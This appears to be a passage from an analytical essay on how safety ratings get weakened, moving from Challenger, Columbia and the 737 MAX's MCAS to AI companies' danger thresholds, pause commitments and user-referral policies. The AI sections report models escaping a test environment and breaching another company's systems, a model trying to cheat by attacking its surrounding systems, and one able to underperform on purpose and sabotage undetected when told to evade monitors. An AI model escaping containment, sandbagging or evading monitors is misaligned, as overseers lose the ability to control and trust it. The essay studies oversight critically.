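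NASA rated parts by what would happen if they failed. "Criticality 1" meant that a single failure could destroy the Shuttle or kill the crew, and "Criticality 1R" meant that the harm would be as bad but the part had a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the joint's rating from November 1980, when NASA listed it as 1R. In the same entry, NASA warned that the joint bent open as pressure rose and that, above 40% of maximum pressure, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the Shuttle programme, told investigators that, based on that wording, he would have rated the joint Criticality 1.

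In December 1982, after more tests, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center raised the joint's severity rating to 1. The upgrade was correct and should have forced a decision, because NASA required such systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the Shuttle could suffer one failure and still end its mission successfully. A joint with only one dependable seal broke that rule. NASA could have redesigned the joint, but in March 1983, a week before the next launch, it waived the rule, which lowered the required response even though the severity rating had gone up.

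Many people also acted as if the backup seal still worked. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve the waiver, had assumed that two seals would work most of the time. Some tracking documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after the change. According to the Rogers Commission, Aldrich later named "misrepresentation of criticality" among the failures behind the Challenger launch.

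### Six waivers of a launch constraint

Hot gas first burned a primary O-ring on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. The reviews before the next flight did not cover it. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, so Marshall's staff recorded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches". The margin was about 5%. Gas was still reaching seals it should never have touched, but reviewers now mainly asked whether the damage was within the limit.

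In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it too.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then placed a launch constraint on all later flights. Under Marshall's written definition, someone had to resolve the problem before the next launch or show that it would not happen on that flight. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he thought he only had to present the latest damage at the readiness review and check that it was "within our experience base". He waived the constraint on that basis for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior managers who approved launches knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints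 to the level above.

The constraint covered only the nozzle joints, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site, had a less dependable backup seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that an erosion analysis that had failed for one kind of joint was suspect for the other.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems, although Thiokol was still testing possible repairs. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-open problems off the list. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking staff mistakenly entered the problem as closed. Challenger launched five days later with no record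 of a constraint or a waiver for that flight.

### From flight safety to maintenance

Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank, and NASA originally required that no debris come off the tank's critical zone. Tiles protected the Orbiter, the Shuttle's winged crew vehicle, from the heat of re-entry. They were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 tiles badly enough that NASA had to replace them.

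The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces foam loss over the next two decades, particularly from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the Orbiter joined the tank. The first known loss from this ramp was in June 1983. NASA recorded it as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that a named organisation had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers closed the anomaly after workers repaired the tiles, and the closure documents didn't mention correcting the cause of the foam loss.

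In 1992 a third known piece of foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted risk", while another decided that foam loss was not a "safety-of-flight issue". These labels contradict each other, because an accepted risk is a real threat that managers choose to tolerate. NASA's definition of an accepted risk also required the circumstances to be unlikely to recur, but foam loss had already recurred. After two flights in 1993, managers closed foam anomalies as "in-family", meaning that NASA had seen and understood the problem before. That label became easier to justify each time foam fell off. Staff increasingly treated foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, to be dealt with by repairing the Orbiter in time for its next flight.

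On 7 October 2002, a piece of the ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off during the launch of Atlantis and gouged the foam on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly. The board responsible for the decision, under Shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's launch, the second after Atlantis's.

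| Label | What it required before the next launch | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality 1 (O-rings, 1982) | A fail-safe design or a waiver | Waived the rule |
| Launch constraint (O-rings, 1985) | A fix, or good reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on that flight | Waived it six times, then lost track of it |
| In-flight anomaly (earlier foam losses) | A fix, or proof that the problem did not threaten the vehicle or crew | Usually closed it, sometimes without correcting the cause |
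| Action (foam, October 2002) | Nothing, if the deadline fell after the launch | Launched twice before the answer was due |

NASA had recorded an in-flight anomaly for every earlier loss of foam that it noticed from the external tank's bipod ramp. When the ramp lost foam during Atlantis's launch in October 2002, NASA only assigned an action to investigate. The rules therefore didn't require managers to discuss the loss at the readiness review for Columbia, and the review documents don't mention it. On 16 January 2003, foam from the bipod ramp on Columbia's tank hit the orbiter's left wing during launch. Columbia broke up on re-entry sixteen days later.

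The accident board thought that a more serious label in October might have changed how managers responded to the strike on Columbia, or even stopped the flight. That is plausible but far from certain, because NASA had closed earlier anomalies on weak reasoning, and after 1997 it flew nine missions while another foam anomaly was still open.

### What a run of safe flights can prove

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers find damage that the design doesn't allow, analyse it and conclude that it is tolerable. The next flight lands safely, which seems to confirm the analysis, and the engineers then treat that damage as normal when they judge later damage. Nobody has to hide anything, and each decision may follow the organisation's own procedures. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission,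 compared it to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which surviving one round persuades the player that the next is safer.

The error is easy to show with numbers. If the chance of disaster on each flight is p, and the flights are independent, the chance of n safe flights in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Before Challenger's last launch, the Shuttle had flown safely 24 times.

| True chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
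|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

Suppose a manager initially thinks the chance of disaster per flight is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. After 24 safe flights, the manager's probability for the safer figure should rise only from 50% to 56%. By the 3/n rule used earlier for hospital alarms, the record is compatible with a disaster rate as high as one flight in eight.

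NASA had less evidence that foam was safe than its flight record suggested. In October 2002, the tank project told the readiness review that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights. But most of those flights provide no evidence about what happens when a large piece of the ramp comes off. This had happened on six known flights, two of which NASA identified only after the Columbia accident. Even if each such loss had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the Orbiter, there would be a 53% chance that all six would be harmless. The accident board estimated that the ramp lost foam on about 10% of flights. If one in ten of those losses destroyed the Orbiter, NASA would lose an Orbiter about once in 100 flights.

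At the same review, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. The board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The office had assumed that the left and right ramps were equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so, and it had left out three earlier foam losses.

The damage itself was more informative than the safe landings. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and found no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the field joints had suffered heat damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

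(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300

This slightly overstates the case, because the pattern was identified after the accident. Still, Challenger's joint was at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so the safe flights in warm weather gave little reason to trust the joint at that temperature.

### Schedule pressure and management choice

Some people never came to see the damage as normal. A Marshall engineer wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was "unacceptable". In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that a field joint failure could kill the crew. His colleague Bob Ebeling believed Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, though he admitted he had not told the right people. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes how Thiokol's engineers warned against launching in the cold, and how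 company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. It says the Rogers Commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. On that account, habit is only part of the explanation, because the managers also made a bad choice.

The 1983 waiver can support either account. Aldrich and another official said NASA approved it so that the next Shuttle could fly. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied that it had any connection with that launch and said everyone had thought the booster was "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

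The evidence of schedule pressure is stronger for Columbia. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the accident board there was no undue pressure, but many staff said there was, and the board sided with the staff. A long delay to the November 2002 flight would have kept the station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made NASA miss the Node 2 date. The board also traced the accident to budget cuts and shifting priorities, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

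Familiarity and the Node 2 schedule are probably both needed to explain the change. Managers were already calling foam an accepted risk in 1992, nine years before NASA drew up the schedule. But familiarity doesn't explain why they dropped the anomaly label in October 2002, after using it for nearly twenty years. The schedule gives them a reason to drop it then.

### How aviation rates a failure

Aircraft makers classify possible failures on a scale before an aircraft enters service, and each failure's category determines how thoroughly they must analyse it.

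| Category | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour | Typical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No calculation of probability |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | Mostly engineering judgement |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or death or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Detailed study of how each part could fail and how failures could combine |
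| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | The same, and no single fault may be enough to cause it |

A failure's severity category depends partly on how the pilots are expected to respond. An engine fire that a crew can easily put out is less severe than one it can't. If the manufacturer overestimates how well the crew will respond, the failure is placed in too low a category and gets too little analysis.

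### The rating for MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. When the nose rose too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a faulty reading could make it push the nose down even when the angle was safe.

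Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed and limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Flight tests then showed poor behaviour near a stall, so Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where air flows over the tail more slowly and the stabiliser has to move further. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash of October 2018, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, concluded that Boeing had raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", as quoted by the aviation site AirInsight.

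That rating assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The higher limit made the rating depend much more on the crew's reaction time. Under the original limit, even a slow pilot would have faced only 0.6 degrees from one activation. Under the new limit, a pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then activate again.

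Because the rating was only "major", Boeing didn't have to do the more rigorous analysis required for a hazardous failure. According to AirlineRatings, KNKT found that Boeing also did not use a simulator to test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated mistaken activations. The assumption about pilots had led to the lower rating, which exempted Boeing from the tests most likely to disprove that assumption. After the crashes, the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft and listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated activations as the first two safety issues, both of which a fuller analysis would probably have found.

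Outside normal flight, Boeing rated the same failure as hazardous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how the safety assessment met the limit of 1 in 10 million. It counted only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. MCAS itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000:

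1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The review team objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and that using it this way was not standard practice.

MCAS became more dangerous while its safety documents fell out of date, which is not a downgrade in the usual sense. The review team found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design changed, and that some papers for the FAA never described the low-speed version. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to a Boeing unit that certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

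### Boeing's defence

The four-second assumption matches FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, confirms that Boeing based its assumptions about pilots on FAA guidance. Boeing also expected crews to treat unwanted MCAS movement like any other runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules when they decided that the MAX didn't need certification as a new aircraft.

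Other people's mistakes contributed to the Lion Air crash too. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors. KNKT also assigned some blame to the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier, according to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

The guidance was a weak basis for the rating. A test pilot knows which failure is coming, while an airline crew may be surprised by several alarms at once. The joint review found no studies to support the FAA's figures, and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond, even when they expected the event. The Lion Air pilots also took longer than Boeing had assumed.

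Boeing had its own reason to doubt the assumption. In 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The session took place about five years before the FAA certified the aircraft, and early enough for Boeing to revisit the rating before it extended MCAS to low speeds.

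## Danger ratings and referral thresholds at AI companies

Companies that build advanced AI models rate the danger of their own products, using categories they wrote themselves. Boeing also rated the failures of its own flight software, but regulators had defined the categories. An AI company's rating describes what a model could do, or help someone do, such as break into a well-defended network. If a model gets a higher rating, the company must add protections or stop work on it.

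Critics and companies argue about three separate questions. The first is whether a model has reached a threshold, which depends mostly on test results. The second is what the company must then do, which depends on the wording of its policy. The third is whether the company later weakened that duty, which depends on how the current policy compares with earlier versions. A company can rate a model correctly and still skip a protection that the rating requires.

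### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. The cybersecurity thresholds follow.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
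| Duty during development | Security controls, plus protections against misalignment if the company uses the model widely in-house | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Duty before release | Protections against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or getting around their controls.

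To rate a model, OpenAI staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can order deeper tests and weighs all the evidence, not only the scores. It then recommends what to do, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model stays below the pass marks, the panel may recommend no further action, so a test that is too hard or badly run can cause undertriage.

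OpenAI partly protects against this by treating any single test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still know the answer.

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its response without rerating any model. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. OpenAI still bans the use of its products for political manipulation, but a model can no longer be rated High for being extremely good at it. As with the easier ambulance target, a review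 of individual ratings would not reveal the change.

Another clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. A reasonable argument for this is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must announce the reduction, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. If every company followed that last condition, no two could keep undercutting each other, but one careless developer could still lead the rest to weaken their safeguards towards its own level.

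### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High capability for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI based this on three tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated company network. No earlier model had passed all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an attack.

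The margin may have been small. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure how consistently a model can attack. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87%, and OpenAI had judged it not consistent enough to be High. With any threshold, a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in duties, so it makes sense to give a borderline model the higher label.

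The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the protections against misalignment that its High label required. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said the protections were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, although OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

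The wording mostly favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's reading depends on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears where the framework describes the risk from a model that could get past the company's own controls. The list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can point to a separate entry on long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. That suggests the drafters connected autonomy with these safeguards, but it doesn't clearly make autonomy a condition for them.

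The Midas Project's case also has a gap. The framework requires these protections for large-scale use inside OpenAI, not for public release. To prove a breach, someone would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and what protections were in place for that use.

OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the company had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. If Calvin is right, OpenAI weakened the required response but kept the High label.

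The wording has mattered more since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began to require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Companies that don't may face millions of dollars in fines. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law sets a low bar, because a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

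In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and EU law. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, far less than the harm the Preparedness Framework addresses. Because there are two documents, a lawyer would have to establish which promises the law covers before deciding whether breaking one is illegal.

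### The dispute over Critical

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Several safety experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, and that the company's policy therefore required it to stop developing them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

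Johnston agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical but saw room for doubt. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that the models might not have exploited the most serious kind. But that phrase applies to only one of the two ways a model can reach Critical. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal. Under that test, the rating depends on whether the attack was new and the target was well defended.

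OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. In August it confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the released one of the two models, as High.

OpenAI had reserved its monitoring for the work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Boeing's low rating for MCAS had a similar effect.

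On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the incident. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model wherever it could act through software tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

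Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The new monitoring reverses the usual incentive to dismiss an alarm. If software finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like FedRAMP's rule on automated exploits, this policy requires evidence to justify the weaker response. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

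OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

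These examples involve a few systems, while the first definition of Critical refers to many. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or it may have read the definition loosely for Astra. If so, it should have read it just as loosely for the unreleased model in July. Publishing both models' results on the same tests would show whether it did.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. The company accepted some overtriage. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while the task would stop for customers who connect their own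 software.

### Whether OpenAI's required response weakened

Critics of the September release could cite the phrase "halt further development" in the framework. OpenAI had instead developed the model under restrictions and released it two days after rating it Critical.

| Date | What OpenAI required or did for a Critical model |
|---|---|
| December 2023, first framework | No further development while the model still scored critical after mitigations |
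| April 2025, second version | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard |
| 7 August 2026, Critical not ruled out | Paused the Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August 2026 | Reported a two-week training pause, kept the largest run on hold and planned a new framework |
| 1 September 2026, Critical confirmed | Required stronger safeguards during development and before release, and judged that Astra had them |

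Under the April 2025 wording, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard would require. Elsewhere, the framework allows development and release once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If OpenAI had specified that standard by 1 September, it could rate Astra Critical and continue developing it without breaking the rule.

OpenAI's decision in August is harder to defend. In February, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that rating. If it had applied the same caution to Astra on 7 August, it would have treated the model as Critical and halted all development until it had specified the standard. Instead it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires a halt only for a confirmed Critical model, and that it confirmed the rating on 1 September. The framework doesn't specify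 what OpenAI must do when it "cannot rule out" a rating, and OpenAI applied a stricter reading in February, when the consequences were smaller.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI met a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards on one model but sets no general standard that they could apply to the next. The 2023 framework was easier to check because it allowed further development only at a score of high or below, and release only at medium or below. The 2025 version removed the medium level and relies on the company's judgement that it has sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI therefore had more discretion from April 2025, well before it built a Critical model.

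The safeguards seem to have improved. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual protections, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. It behaved better than Sol without such instructions. Still, OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second layer of protection in case the model's training fails, and that layer has become less reliable.

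In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. When it rated Astra, it was still using the April 2025 version, which its announcement linked to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI promised an approach that would "extend" beyond the current framework.

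OpenAI left the duty to halt in place for the September release, but read it narrowly and added monitoring that the framework hadn't spelled out. The rewrite could make the narrow reading permanent, for example by replacing "halt further development" with a duty to add safeguards. That might be a reasonable rule, but it would be weaker, because a company can add safeguards without stopping development. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

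### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training or release if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. From October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

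This is a clearer downgrade than anything in OpenAI's documents, because Anthropic removed the duty itself. Its main argument was that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, and a pause could increase the total danger if it only gave a less careful company the lead. But the argument is about Anthropic's competitors, so it would justify dropping the duty however dangerous Anthropic's own models became.

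In November the dispute moved to whether Anthropic had reached the threshold in its policy for AI that greatly speeds up the development of further AI. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference.

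In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If METR is right, readers would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was. They can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers speed up, which is plausible but also convenient for the company.

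On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The timing doesn't show that METR's reviews prompted the disclosure, since a company preparing to sell shares has its own reasons to disclose such things. Anthropic also gave different grounds for its decision, which it said was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Its threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration.

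The distinction affects how to judge the August report. If Anthropic had already observed enough acceleration to meet the threshold, someone would need to ask when it first observed this and whether the August assessment was too low. A decision based on expected acceleration raises those questions less directly. Anthropic may sincerely have relied on its forecast, but an auditor would want to see the forecasts it was using in both August and November.

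### The Tumbler Ridge account

AI companies also rate their users. If someone appears to be planning violence, staff may close the account, tell the police or do both, and each response has its own threshold. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how reviewers assess activity that software has flagged. They can send it for closer human review, dismiss it or give it a lower priority.

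In February 2026 there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described what the company had done in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking the company's rules but didn't refer it to the police, because they had found no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

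The case therefore got a strong response inside OpenAI but none outside it. A ban doesn't stop someone from carrying out an attack, and the company may no longer see what the person does next. The case can still look finished, because a ban is the most severe step staff can take on the platform.

OpenAI had begun to loosen its referral threshold some months before O'Leary's letter, because it recognised that a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. The change is sensible, since someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

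This doesn't prove that the reviewers made a mistake, because the fault may have been in the old threshold rather than in how they applied it. It also isn't a fair test of the new criteria, because OpenAI reached that conclusion after learning what the user had done. To judge the reviewers' decision, someone would have to read the conversations as they stood in June 2025.

### Missed threats and false referrals

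A looser referral threshold catches more attackers but also sends the police to more harmless people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of the 100, along with about 50,000 harmless users (one in every 10,000). Human reviewers then choose whom to refer to the police.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 72 | 81 |
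| Harmless users referred | 500 | 2,500 |
| Share of referrals that are real | 12.6% | 3.1% |

Under the looser threshold, the company refers nine more attackers and 2,000 more harmless people to the police, or about 222 harmless people for each extra attacker. If the police can prevent only a third of the attacks they hear about, that rises to about 667 harmless people for each attack prevented. Neither threshold helps with the ten attackers whom the software never flagged, so better detection might save more lives than a looser threshold.

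Whether 667 is too many depends on what happens to those people. A careful conversation with a trained officer might be acceptable if it helps prevent a mass killing. But a visit from armed police can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. A referral also gives the police private conversations, which they may use for other purposes in some countries. If users learn that talking about violent thoughts can lead to a police visit, some who need help may stop talking about them. Police who receive thousands of weak referrals may also start to take all referrals less seriously, as nurses do with alarms.

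OpenAI can reduce this trade-off by checking uncertain cases further before deciding whether to refer them, as it does when it asks a behavioural expert to read the conversation. It has also promised to direct users in distress to local support. These steps give reviewers options between ignoring a case and calling the police, but they don't replace a referral when an attack seems close.

Complaints also reveal overreactions more often than missed threats. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a dangerous conversation, because the user is content and the potential victims don't know about it. If OpenAI adjusted its thresholds only in response to complaints, they would tend to become less sensitive until something terrible happened. This would resemble the normalization of deviance at NASA, because each month without an incident would seem to confirm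 that the dismissals were right.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria changed anything. They would also need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many they dismissed, and how many referrals the police found credible. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

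Reports of child sexual exploitation are far more common than reports of violent threats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US national clearinghouse for the first half of 2026. The two offences differ in how often they occur and how easily software can recognise them. US law also requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, while OpenAI largely sets its own threshold for reporting threats of violence. The missing baseline matters because a company that sets its own threshold can raise it without breaking any rule.

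### How a provider can leave the EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act also lets companies rate some of their own products, but the law defines the high-risk category and its exceptions. It lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The duties of a high-risk system's provider include managing its risks, keeping technical documentation, building in automatic logging and making human oversight possible.

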